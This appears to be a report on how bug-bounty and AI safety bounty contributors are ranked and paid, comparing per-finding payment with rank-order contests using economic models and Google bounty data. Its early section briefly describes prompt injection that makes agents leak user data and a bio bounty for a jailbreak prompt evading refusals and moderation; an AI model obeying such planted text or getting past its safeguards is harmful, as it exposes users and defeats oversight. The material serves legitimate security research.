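# Relative-performance rankings as incentives for AI safety and bug-bounty contributors

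## How bug hunters and AI safety testers are ranked and rewarded

Companies often pay outsiders to find flaws in their software or AI systems. Several of the organisations that handle these payments also give people points or credit for accepted work and rank them by score on a public leaderboard. A high rank can bring money, invitations to restricted work or a better reputation in the field, and organisers hope this makes people search harder. In this report, a contributor is any person, team or company that looks for flaws in someone else's system, or does AI safety research, for reward or credit.

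One of the three main settings in which contributors work is the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The code-hosting company GitHub has run one for more than a decade. In July 2026 it replaced its payment ranges with a fixed payment for each level of severity: $250 for low, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical (GitHub, 2026). Some other programmes pay much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI's security bounty offers a base payment of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, and that bonuses can raise the total to $172,000.

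A safety bounty pays outsiders for reporting harmful or unintended behaviour of an AI system, even when the cause isn't considered a security flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened one to the public on 25 March 2026. Much of it covers agents, which are AI products that browse, click and write on a user's behalf. Contributors can report prompt injections, for instance, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and obeys, causing it to leak the user's data or do other harm. The attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents that carry out forbidden actions on its own website at scale, of model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and of ways around its account bans and its controls against automation. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and does not pay for results such as rude language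 or easily searchable information. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd and pays at most $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that propose clear remedies.

In a red-teaming competition, contributors try to make AI systems fail during a timed event, and the organiser scores them against one another. Prize rules vary by event. Safety bounties can also make contributors compete for a main prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, offered $25,000 to the first contributor to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions it ought to refuse, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. Whoever came second could receive only a smaller, discretionary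 award. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

### From a report to a rank

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many clients, documents its procedures in enough detail to trace a report from start to finish. Suppose a contributor finds that a website lets users save code in their profile, and that the code runs in the browser of anyone who opens the profile. The contributor writes a report with a specific title, numbered steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration, and a description of the damage an attacker could do.

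HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* describes what happens after a contributor reports a flaw. The contributor immediately gets an automatic acknowledgement. Within about two to four business days, an analyst from HackerOne or the client checks whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is within the programme's scope, a step known in the industry as triage. The client then confirms the impact, which takes roughly another four to ten days, and decides on the bounty. Payment arrives around two weeks after submission, although HackerOne marks these timings as provisional. Engineers fix the flaw, and the contributor and client may later agree to make the report public.

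Many reports do not get that far. An analyst who cannot reproduce the problem asks for more information, and if the contributor does not reply for over 30 days, the report closes without penalty. HackerOne's *Report States* lists other outcomes. The client may close a report as "informative" if the information is correct but calls for no action, or as "not applicable" if the report shows no reproducible problem. Spam is a separate category. Duplicates, which report a real flaw that someone else reported first, are probably the most frustrating outcome for a skilled contributor. They usually earn no bounty, since HackerOne requires that the flaw be previously unknown.

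Each outcome changes the contributor's reputation, which on HackerOne is a running total of points. As HackerOne's *Reputation* explains, everyone starts with 100; a valid report adds points, a baseless one takes some away, and a bounty adds more points the larger it is by that programme's own standards. For one of its most consequential boards HackerOne then combines reputation with two further measures. Signal reflects how reliably a contributor's reports turn out to be valid, and impact reflects how severe the findings are. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* gives the formula, which uses only the last 90 days of activity:

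score = reputation × signal percentile × impact percentile

For example, a hypothetical contributor who gained 200 points of reputation and is at the 50th percentile for both signal and impact scores 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50. A second contributor who gained only 100 points, but is at the 90th percentile for signal and the 80th for impact, scores 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 and ranks higher. HackerOne calculates both percentiles against all other eligible contributors, so a contributor's score, as well as their rank, can fall because others improved.

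### Many boards on one platform

HackerOne used to have a single board, which ranked everyone by accumulated reputation. It added others, as it put it in HackerOne's *Announcing new leaderboards*, to give contributors a broader view of their achievements. The present set appears in HackerOne's *Leaderboards*:

| Board | What decides the order |
|---|---|
| Highest Reputation | Reputation from all reports |
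| Highest Critical Reputation | Reputation gained from high-severity and critical findings |
| OWASP | Reputation gained within one type of flaw, such as injection or broken authentication |
| Country | Reputation gained, among contributors who chose to list their country |
| Asset Types | Reputation gained on one kind of target |
| Up and Comers | Reputation gained by people whose first valid report came within the last 90 days |
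| Most Upvoted | Votes from readers of published reports |
| CTF Talent | Points from HackerOne's training puzzles |

There is also a 90-day board. Users can restrict most boards to programmes that pay bounties or to those that accept reports without paying, and HackerOne now lists individual researchers separately from AI-powered collectives. One contributor therefore holds many ranks at once. Someone who specialises in injection flaws might rank in the thousands overall, in the top fifty for injection and in the top ten in their country.

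In its announcement of the newcomers' board, HackerOne quoted a contributor who called it "daunting to go up against veterans" with years of practice and high reputations. The quotation illustrates why people wanted the board, but HackerOne chose it to advertise its own product, so it doesn't show how many people feel the same. The 90-day window answers a similar complaint. In *Introducing The 90 day Hacker Leaderboard and Revamped Invitations*, Long addressed it to new contributors who had looked at the reputation of established ones and concluded that catching up would take forever.

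### What a rank brings

Prize money is the least common reward for rank in ordinary bug bounties. Google's *0x0A Leaderboard* ranks the company's bug hunters by their total earnings, but they receive no additional payment for their rank. Prizes for finishing ahead of others are found mainly in timed events, namely red-teaming competitions and HackerOne's live hacking events, which bring selected contributors together to work on a client's systems for a few weeks.

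Access matters more in everyday work, because many clients run private programmes that only invited contributors may join. To be eligible on HackerOne, a contributor needs an established reputation, a signal score that is not negative and a clean disciplinary record. Among eligible contributors, a higher rank on the 90-day board gives a higher chance of getting the next invitation. HackerOne illustrates this with four contributors whose chances are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, though Long cautioned that these are not the real odds. HackerOne deliberately limits the number of invitations. According to its *Invitations*, each private programme has a target for the number of reports it receives in 30 days, and HackerOne sends more invitations when a programme falls short and stops when it reaches the target. The rival platform Intigriti likewise told clients in 2021 that its leaderboard points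 help them find people for private work.

Places at live events are scarcer still. Under the 2025 rules, HackerOne invited between 30 and a little over 100 contributors to each event and filled many of the places from ranked lists, so past success helped decide who got further chances to earn rewards. Up to 20 places went to the contributors who had earned the most in rewards at the three previous events. Up to five went to those with more than 10,000 reputation points who had earned the most in the last 180 days. Up to three could go to people who had never attended, provided they already had 5,000 points.

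Other kinds of access depend on a contributor's record but not on rank. GitHub's invitation-only tier pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw and $1,000 for a low-severity one, three and four times the public rates respectively. A contributor qualifies with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings, however many others do. HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program* likewise gives badges, software licences and branded clothing to everyone who reaches a fixed number of points in a season.

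Limits on how much a person may submit also work by threshold, so a newcomer can meet the requirements without outranking anyone. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* lets each client set a minimum signal, from −1.0 to 7.0, for contributors who want to report freely. Under HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, contributors below the minimum get three trial reports, shared across all the programmes for which they fall short. One validated report on any programme restores all three, but anyone who uses them up without a success must wait up to 90 days. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* allows a restricted contributor one report awaiting review at a time and six reports a week. Bugcrowd lifts the restriction once at least seven days have passed and more than half of the person's reports have proved accurate.

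The remaining reward is reputation in the everyday sense, the regard of peers and employers. Microsoft has for years used Black Hat USA, a large security conference, to name the researchers with the greatest impact, and in 2019 it introduced a points system to make the choice more predictable (Microsoft, 2019). In HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 62 per cent of respondents said that they hack to advance their careers, but this doesn't show whether employers look at leaderboards when hiring.

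### Paying for findings, paying for rank

All these arrangements are based on two ways of paying contributors. Payment per finding rewards a contributor for their own accepted finding, regardless of how others did. GitHub, for example, pays $5,000 for a high-severity flaw whether its finder had the best or worst month on the programme. A rank-order contest bases rewards only on the order in which contributors finish. An organiser might pay $10,000, $5,000 and $2,000 to the top three in a weekend of bug hunting, even if the winner found only one minor flaw.

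Real programmes combine payment per finding with rewards for relative performance. A bug bounty comes close to paying per finding, but under the rule on duplicates, only the first contributor to report a flaw is paid for it. A private programme may pay a fixed price for every flaw but choose who can take part by rank.

Three more terms describe what stands between a contributor's work and the result that the organiser sees.

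Hidden effort is work that the organiser can only infer from results. To the organiser, a contributor who reads source code for three weeks and finds nothing looks the same as one who never started. HackerOne makes some effort visible by offering clients "Spot Checks", small assignments that it describes as "pay-for-effort", where contributors provide proof of what they covered. In the usual bounty, however, the client sees little besides the reports.

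A common shock is a circumstance that raises or lowers every contributor's results. For example, if a company rewrites its login system with unusual care a week before a bug-hunting event, everyone finds fewer bugs, however hard they try.

Private luck is chance that affects only one contributor's result. For example, someone who happens to test a page an hour after a developer introduces an error may earn the bounty for a critical bug with ten minutes' work.

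The choice of a ranking depends on two questions. One is whether a ranking still motivates people when their skill differs widely. By 2021 HackerOne had over a million registered users, many of them still learning, and its 90-day board lists 100 names. A contributor near hundredth place has an obvious reason to work harder this month, but it is much less clear whether the board motivates someone who could double their effort and remain far below that, or a leader whom nobody is likely to catch.

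A client can count valid reports and grade their severity, but it cannot count the hours contributors work. It often cannot tell whether a month with few reports resulted from idleness, a hardened target or bad luck. Ranks and payments per finding both depend on these imperfect measures of effort, but they expose contributors to different sources of error.

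## Choosing between payment by rank and payment per finding

A price list like GitHub's sets the payment for a flaw before anyone knows how hard flaws will be to find, which is risky when the target is new. Suppose an AI developer offers $5,000 for every prompt that defeats a safeguard it has just built. If the safeguard is weak, contributors may find fifty such prompts in a weekend, and the developer owes $250,000. If it is strong, capable people may work all weekend for nothing and stay away next time. A $20,000 prize fund divided by rank costs the developer $20,000 in either case, provided that somebody finds something to rank. The average payment per prompt then depends on how hard the prompts are to find. It is $400 if contributors find fifty and $5,000 if they find four.

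Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives* (1983), saw the great attraction of competitive pay as its flexibility when no one knows in advance how hard a task will be. They compared it to marking exams. A teacher who does not know how hard a test will be cannot sensibly promise an A for 90 points, but can promise one to the best students in the class.

Ranking results can also be easier than measuring them. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, pointed out that employers typically pay salespeople for what they sell, which is easy to count, whereas executives, whose effect on profit is hard to isolate, compete for promotion. Bug bounties look more like sales. Triage staff have to decide whether each report is valid and how severe the flaw is anyway, so a ranking saves them no work. AI safety research may be more like executive work, since judges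 can often tell which of two papers is better without being able to put a price on either.

A ranking also throws information away. Someone who wins by one point gets the same prize as someone who wins by a hundred, so it isn't obvious that rank prizes can make people work as hard as payment per finding does.

### Two contributors of equal skill

Lazear and Rosen showed that they can. Their paper is about careers, and effort in it means the skill that a worker builds up early on, but the algebra fits a shorter contest equally well. Take two contributors of equal skill who test the same system for a fortnight. Each one's result, in points, is

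result = effort + luck

Effort is the number of points a contributor's work produces on average. Luck averages zero and is independent for the two contributors. Each extra unit of effort is a greater burden on the contributor than the one before, in time and tedium. The organiser sees only the results, and gives a larger prize to the winner and a smaller one to the loser. The difference between the prizes is the prize spread, W.

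A contributor wins if their lead in effort is bigger than their rival's lead in luck. When both work equally hard, each wins half the time, and one more unit of effort changes the outcome only where luck has left the two almost level. How often that happens depends on g, the probability density of the difference in luck. Its value at zero, g(0), is roughly the increase in the chance of winning that one more unit of effort brings. Each contributor therefore keeps adding effort until

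W × g(0) = marginal cost of effort

The prizes affect this condition only through the difference between them, so adding $500 to both may attract more entrants but won't make them work harder. Luck weakens the incentive. If each contributor's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves how much an extra hour of work raises a contributor's chance of winning.

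Under payment per finding, a contributor who earns r dollars a point works until r equals the marginal cost of effort. An organiser can get the same effort from a contest by setting W = r/g(0). Lazear and Rosen proved that the two schemes lead to the same effort and the same expected income if organisers compete for contributors and contributors are risk-neutral, caring only about their average earnings.

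For example, suppose a point is worth $100 to the client, the marginal cost of effort is $5 times the effort already made, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g(0) is about 0.028, and the spread has to be $3,545.

| | Payment per point | Two prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $100 a point | $3,772 to the winner, $228 to the loser |
| Effort of each contributor | 20 points | 20 points |
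| Average pay | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the effort | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The equivalence no longer holds if luck matters too much or too little. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the spread would have to double to $7,090, and if average pay stayed at $2,000, the loser would owe the organiser $1,545. Lazear and Rosen allow for this by treating part of the prize money as entrance fees that the players stake against one another. A bounty programme could not realistically charge unsuccessful contributors, so it would have to accept less effort or pay more than the results are worth.

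With a standard deviation of only 3 points, the formula gives prizes of $2,532 and $1,468. A contributor who does nothing is almost certain to collect $1,468, while one who works as hard as their rival can expect a net $1,000, or $2,000 minus $1,000 worth of effort. Doing nothing pays better, so the two cannot settle at 20 points each. Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests are feasible only where chance is a significant factor, and Nalebuff and Stiglitz reached much the same result.

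Most people care about risk, and in the example pay varies more under the contest, with a standard deviation of $1,772 compared with $1,000 under payment per point. Lazear and Rosen could not find a general rule for which scheme cautious workers prefer. In their numerical examples, people with more income from elsewhere preferred the contest over a wider range of luck. If that carries over, a salaried engineer who hunts bugs at weekends would mind the risk of a contest less than someone who lives on bounties. Frequent reporting helps the full-time hunter under either scheme, because luck that changes from week to week partly averages out over a year.

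### When comparison removes noise

So far, luck has affected each contributor separately. A common shock, which affects both, strengthens the case for payment by rank. If the target is unusually hard, both contributors earn less under payment per finding, even though they worked as hard as ever. Under payment by rank, their order and their prizes stay the same.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed how to pay a group of people when the organiser cannot see what each of them does. He found that comparing them is useful only for the information it provides, and that "competition per se is worthless." This conclusion applies to people who weigh money against effort. Such models leave out any pleasure in winning and pride in a public rank, which may matter a good deal on a platform where most leaderboard places carry no prize money.

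Subtracting one contributor's result from another's removes the shock common to both but leaves the private luck of each. Let σc be the standard deviation of the common shock and σi that of each contributor's private luck, and assume that they are independent. A contributor's own result then varies around their effort with a variance of σc² + σi², while the difference between two contributors' results has a variance of 2σi². Comparison with one rival is therefore less noisy than the contributor's own result only if σc² is greater than σi².

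| σc | σi | Variance of own result | Variance of difference from one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 500 | 800 |
| 0 | 22.4 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the difficulty of the target accounts for most of the variation, so comparing two contributors removes more than half the noise. The middle row swaps the two values. A contributor's own result is as noisy as before, but the comparison is now noisier than that result, because it removes a small common shock and adds the other contributor's luck, which varies more. With no common shock, comparing two contributors doubles the noise.

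*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) proved more general versions of these results for a risk-neutral organiser and risk-averse contributors. With no common shock, the best contest is always worse than the best scheme that pays each person for their own output. When the common shock varies widely enough, the best contest is better. Nalebuff and Stiglitz likewise found that the organiser should pay people individually when their results are independent.

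Green and Stokey also found that if there is any common shock, a contest with enough contributors beats individual payment, and in a very large field the organiser does as well as if they could observe the shock directly. One rival's result is a poor guide to how hard the target was, because the rival may have been lucky, but the average of many rivals' results is a much better guide. If everyone makes the same effort, the difference between one contributor's result and the average of m others has a variance of σi²(1 + 1/m). In the middle row of the table, this variance is 800 with one rival, 500 with four and 444 with nine, and the last figure is lower than the variance of the contributor's own result. In the bottom row, no number of rivals brings the variance below that of the contributor's own result, because there is no common shock to remove.

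These results suggest that rank prizes are likely to work as the theory intends at live hacking events, where everyone tests the same client's systems in the same weeks and the client may not know beforehand whether those systems have many flaws. A red-teaming competition in which everyone attacks the same AI model is an even better fit, because an unexpectedly robust model lowers everyone's scores. Even in these settings, contributors who specialise in different parts of the target have fewer difficulties in common than it appears, since a hardened login page makes little difference to someone testing payments.

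Contributors on a platform-wide board share far fewer shocks. HackerOne's 90-day leaderboard compares someone who spent the quarter on a bank's mobile app with someone who spent it on a games company's servers. A few shocks affect both, such as the discovery of a flaw in a widely used software library or the release of a better search tool. But most of what makes one target harder than another that quarter isn't shared, so it affects the ranking as luck would. A platform that awards invitations or prize money by such a rank is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one. Ranking people within a single programme restores some of the shared shocks but makes the groups smaller.

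An organiser can also correct pay for a common shock without ranking anybody. If the average number of findings per contributor at an event drops by half, the organiser can raise the payment for each finding afterwards. Unlike ranking, this keeps the information about how far apart contributors were. But contributors have to trust the organiser to adjust the payment fairly, whereas a prize fund commits the money in advance.

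Another option is to reward contributors for meeting a fixed standard, such as the one for entry to GitHub's invitation-only tier. Lazear and Rosen showed that beating a standard can motivate risk-neutral workers just as well as beating an opponent. With a standard, a contributor's reward doesn't depend on a rival's luck, but it still depends on conditions that affect everyone. When a target turns out to be exceptionally hard, most people miss the standard through no fault of their own.

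Under payment per finding, people also compete with each other if only one finder of each flaw gets the bounty. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, modelled this as a contest in which each person decides whether to search, at a cost known only to them. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw, and one finder, picked at random, gets the whole prize. With a bounty of $10,000 and a 50 per cent chance of success, searching alone is worth $5,000 on average. It is worth $3,750 if one other person is certain to search and about $1,000 if nine others are. Someone whose time costs $2,000 would search in the first two cases but not the third. Gersbach and colleagues showed that inviting more people can even lower the probability that anyone finds the flaw. Real programmes usually pay whoever reports first, so speed matters too, but having many rivals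 can still discourage people from searching, as it does under payment by rank.

### What the organiser needs to see

Both schemes pay for results because effort is hidden. If an organiser can monitor effort cheaply and reliably, Lazear and Rosen advise paying for the effort itself, because the contributor then doesn't bear the risk of bad luck. In security work this might mean a day rate, or a fixed fee per assignment as in HackerOne's Spot Checks. Paying for effort suits a client who wants to know whether a component is sound. A careful search that finds nothing is valuable to that client, but the contributor would earn nothing for it under payment per finding and would place low in a ranking.

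Monitoring should be easier when the organiser hosts the target AI model, because the organiser can log every prompt. But the log is a poor basis for pay unless someone judges its contents. Contributors paid per prompt will submit large numbers of prompts, which a simple script can generate.

When effort is hidden, incentives work only if results are visible and depend on effort. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Ho and colleagues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Bonuses worked if workers believed that trying harder would produce better work. A contributor who thinks that finding critical flaws is a matter of chance has little reason to work harder for a higher payment per finding or a bigger prize.

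A ranking also requires that contributors face the same task, with the same version of the system, the same access and the same hours. If only one contributor has the source code, the ranking will partly reflect that advantage.

### Planting bugs to reveal who searched

An organiser can plant a known flaw to learn whether a contributor who reports nothing has searched. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) proposed planting bugs in software before a bounty programme opens and using them to estimate how many people are active and how far they have probed.

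Suppose an organiser plants three flaws in a component, and a diligent tester has an independent 60 per cent chance of finding each one. A diligent tester would miss all three only 6.4 per cent of the time, so a contributor who claims to have spent two weeks on the component but reports none of them has probably not searched it properly. This inference depends on the accuracy of the 60 per cent figure, which the organiser would have to estimate by trying the planted flaws on testers whose work it can watch.

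For Gersbach and colleagues, the main purpose of planting bugs is to get more people to search. A bounty on a real bug may never be payable because the bug may not exist, whereas a planted bug certainly exists and the organiser can make it as easy to find as it likes. In one of their examples, there are two potential contributors, a real bug exists with probability one half, and each person who searches has an even chance of finding it if it exists. The organiser values the find at 2 and can promise at most 0.5 in total rewards. Search costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the organiser spends the whole budget on the real bug, only people with costs below about 0.12 search. If it moves part of the money to a planted bug that everyone who searches will find, people with costs up to about 0.22 search, and the organiser's expected net benefit rises from 0.088 to 0.111. One planted bug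 achieves the full gain in this model. It helps most when the organiser places a high value on finding real bugs, when they are likely to exist, or when the budget is small.

Contributors would need some protection against an organiser who, to save money, could call a genuine flaw a planted one and pay the lower price for it, or advertise a planted bug that was never there. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code at the start. This keeps the code hidden and prevents the organiser from changing it before revealing it at the end. They also suggest an encrypted copy that contributors can unlock afterwards, a sworn statement from a notary, or a zero-knowledge proof, which would establish at the outset that the bug exists without revealing where it is.

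The proposal is theoretical and has some foreseeable practical problems. Contributors might look for the easy planted bug and then stop. They might also tell one another where it is, which would ruin it as a measure of effort. Criminals can also exploit a bug planted in a live system, so it is safer to plant it in a separate test copy.

### What higher prices did at Google

Google provides the best evidence of what a price list can do by itself. In July 2024 it raised rewards that had hardly changed since 2013 in its main bounty programme. The maximum for flaws in the most sensitive group of products, Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest-priority products stayed roughly the same. The new prices also changed how contributors could climb Google's earnings leaderboard, but rank there brings no extra payment, so the obvious difference for them was the payment for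 each finding.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December. They counted 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people, leaving out duplicates and any from special grants or live events. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose price lists had not changed, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software.

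| Flaws in the main programme | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 |

Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the payment is associated with about a fifth more flaws. The elasticity was much higher for exceptional reports and higher still for Tier 0 flaws, which rose by three a month. The estimate for Tier 0 is 7.2, but there were so few of these flaws that the plausible range runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Tier 2 flaws, which are in Google's ordinary products, fell by 15 percentage points as a share of the total. Contributors seem to have moved towards the work that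 now paid best.

The evidence that the new prices caused these changes is stronger for Tier 0 than for the total. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, as opposed to a trend that was already under way. They found a jump of about 2.3 flaws a month for Tier 0. For all flaws, they estimated a jump of ten a month, but the margin of error ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. Google's cloud products also got their own bounty programme that October. Without those products, the overall increase disappears, but the increases in Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports remain.

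Contributors who already knew the programme accounted for much of the gain in valuable flaws. Newcomers also helped. The number of first-time contributors per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Few had moved over from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues think that participants include both professionals, who go where the pay is better, and people who find a flaw by chance while using a product and report it for whatever reward is on offer. That fits the pattern, but the data could not show whether the productive newcomers were more skilled, tried harder because of the higher rewards, or came from rival companies' programmes.

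The comparison programmes showed no significant change in the number of flaws, but their average payment rose by 76 per cent although their price lists didn't change, so they aren't a fully stable benchmark. Wang and colleagues could not observe how many flaws Google's software contained at any time, or what private brokers were offering for them. They ended the main analysis in 2024 because AI tools for finding bugs spread quickly in 2025 and several competitors raised their rewards. Total reports kept growing through September 2025, while Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports seemed to decline later in the year, possibly because contributors had already found the easier ones.

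Raising prices was also expensive. Multiplying the monthly number of flaws by the average payment gives a bill of about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 after it. Each additional flaw cost roughly $11,500, since Google also paid the new prices for flaws it would have received anyway. A fixed prize fund would have capped the bill, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would have attracted the same people to the same flaws. Under the theory, a ranking is also not the better choice for a group like Google's contributors, who are spread over hundreds of products.

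## Predicting who tries harder and who gives up when skill differs

Contributors on the same leaderboard can differ greatly in how much they find. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins*, a security consultancy's review of a study by Ellis and colleagues, gives figures for 61 programmes on HackerOne over 23 months and for Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7 per cent of participants who had each sold ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties, while the other 93 per cent earned 2,523. The top 1 per cent, six people on HackerOne and seven at Facebook, earned 435 bounties, about a tenth of the total.

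Trail of Bits sells code audits and used these figures to argue against bounties, but other records show a similar pattern. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) counted the bounties each contributor earned in each of 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Among the more productive contributors, the counts follow a power law with an exponent of 1.63, so about a third as many people reach 20 bounties as reach ten.

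Headline figures make the inequality look much greater, because they include everyone who ever opened an account. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounties Continue to Rise, but Market Has Its Own 1% Problem* put HackerOne's sign-ups at over half a million. HackerOne's chief executive at the time said only about 5,000 of them were doing really well. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) collected the 124,172 flaws that HackerOne listed publicly between January 2014 and November 2021, which were credited to 14,371 people. HackerOne had over a million registered users by then, so fewer than 1.5 per cent of accounts appear in the list. The share of accounts with a valid report is probably higher, since the public list covers only about a fifth of the flaws that HackerOne handles.

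Counting dormant accounts makes earnings look more unequal but doesn't change the competition, because someone deciding whether to work this month competes only with people who take part. If nine people sign up and do nothing for every one who takes part, the 7 per cent who earned 39 per cent of the bounties become 0.7 per cent of accounts. Excluding every account without a finding is also a mistake, because some of those people tried, found nothing and gave up. It is better to measure inequality among everyone who has made a start, for example by submitting a report of any kind.

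Counts of findings also mix skill with time and tools. Someone who hunts bugs every day will find more than an equally skilled person who does it one weekend a month. According to *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018), the most productive contributor on the platform Open Bug Bounty had disclosed over 23,000 flaws of a single type, a total that would be hard to reach without some automation. Skill can also be specific to a target. HackerOne found in its own data that the average payout rises as a contributor finds more valid bugs in one programme. The company attributes this to growing familiarity with the code, but better contributors may also be more likely to stay.

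Scores that average over reports come closer to measuring skill. *Hackers' self-selection in crowdsourced bug bounty programs* (Jo, 2020) treats HackerOne's reputation score as a measure of experience, and its signal and impact scores as measures of performance. Even signal and impact depend on which programmes a person chose. Ratings from repeated contests avoid that problem when all entrants attempt the same tasks. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) describes in detail how TopCoder, a platform that runs programming contests, rates entrants with a version of the Elo system from chess. Before a contest, the system uses existing ratings to estimate each entrant's chance of beating every other entrant, then adds up these chances to get an expected rank. Entrants gain rating points if they finish above their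 expected rank and lose points if they finish below it, and newcomers' ratings change fastest. Such ratings are harder to produce for AI safety research, because projects differ and few people complete enough of them to establish a rating.

### Two contributors of unequal skill

A chance of winning, estimated from past results, is enough to predict how a skill gap affects effort in the simplest case. Take Lazear and Rosen's two contributors again, but suppose that one of them, the favourite, would finish Δ points ahead on average if both worked equally hard. The other is the underdog. Each one's result is now

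result = skill + effort + luck

Extra effort still matters only in a near tie, where one more point could save the win for the favourite or snatch it for the underdog. Both therefore gain the same amount from another point of effort. If effort also costs them the same, they choose the same amount of it, their efforts cancel out, and the gap between their expected results is still Δ. Both keep adding effort until

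W × g(Δ) = marginal cost of effort

When two contributors are equally skilled, their incentive to work harder depends on the prize spread, W, and on g(0), the peak of the probability density of the difference in their luck. With a skill gap of Δ, g(0) is replaced by g(Δ), which is lower because near ties are rarer. Both contributors then work less, the underdog because extra effort probably won't be enough to win and the favourite because it probably isn't needed. This fall in effort when a contributor sees little chance of changing their rank is called the discouragement effect.

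Suppose that the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σd. (If each person's own luck has a standard deviation of σ, then σd is σ√2.) The share of the incentive that survives the skill gap is

g(Δ) / g(0) = exp(−Δ² / 2σd²)

The table takes σd as 10 points, the prize spread as $1,250 and the marginal cost of effort as $5 times the effort already made.

| Skill gap Δ | Favourite's chance of winning | Marginal incentive left | Effort of each |
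|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 69% | 88% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 84% | 61% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 98% | 14% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 |

Small gaps in skill weaken the incentive to work only slightly. When the stronger person wins two times out of three, about nine-tenths of the incentive remains. It then falls faster as the gap widens, and at a gap of 20 points both contributors have nearly stopped working.

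The second and third columns depend only on the ratio of Δ to σd, so an organiser doesn't need to measure them separately. Under the model, 44 per cent of the incentive remains if one contributor has beaten another in nine out of ten comparable events, and 7 per cent remains if the record is 99 out of 100.

A larger prize spread can make up for a moderate skill gap. At a gap of 10 points, raising the spread by about two-thirds brings effort back to 10 points. At a gap of 20, the organiser would have to multiply the spread by more than seven, to about $9,200, and even that would fail because the underdog would still win only about 2 per cent of the time. The underdog would put in $250 worth of effort to earn about $210 on average, and so would do better not to try.

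### Why some luck helps an unequal field

When contestants are equally skilled, more luck in the outcome lowers effort. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) cites a general version of this result for the Lazear–Rosen model, which holds for any number of contestants and any division of the prizes, provided luck becomes more spread out at every point of its distribution.

Between unequals, luck has a second effect. It gives the underdog a chance and the favourite something to worry about. Written out in full, the density is

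g(Δ) = exp(−Δ² / 2σd²) / (σd√(2π))

More luck raises the exponential term, because upsets become more likely, and lowers the value of the fraction by increasing σd in the denominator. Setting the derivative with respect to σd to zero shows that the incentive is greatest when σd equals |Δ|. With the same prize and costs as before, effort changes like this:

| σd | Effort of each, equal skill | Effort of each, gap of 20 |
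|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

For the unequal pair, doubling σd from 10 to 20 more than doubles effort, but doubling it again to 40 reduces effort. At the level of luck that produces the most effort, the favourite still wins 84 per cent of the time.

Only luck that differs between contributors helps, because a shock common to all of them cancels out when the organiser compares results. An organiser could add this kind of luck by giving each contributor a randomly chosen part of the system to test. The final ranking would then be a weaker measure of skill, which matters if the organiser also uses it to issue invitations. Even with the ideal amount of luck, the unequal pair work less than equals would with the same amount.

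### Does the favourite really slacken?

The theory predicts the stronger player's response to a skill gap less reliably than the weaker player's. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compared the models that economists commonly use and found that the familiar prediction, that both players cut back, is a "knife-edge case". It requires skill to work like a head start, adding a fixed number of points to whatever a person does. In other models, the stronger player works harder as the gap grows while the weaker one eases off, and total effort can rise or fall.

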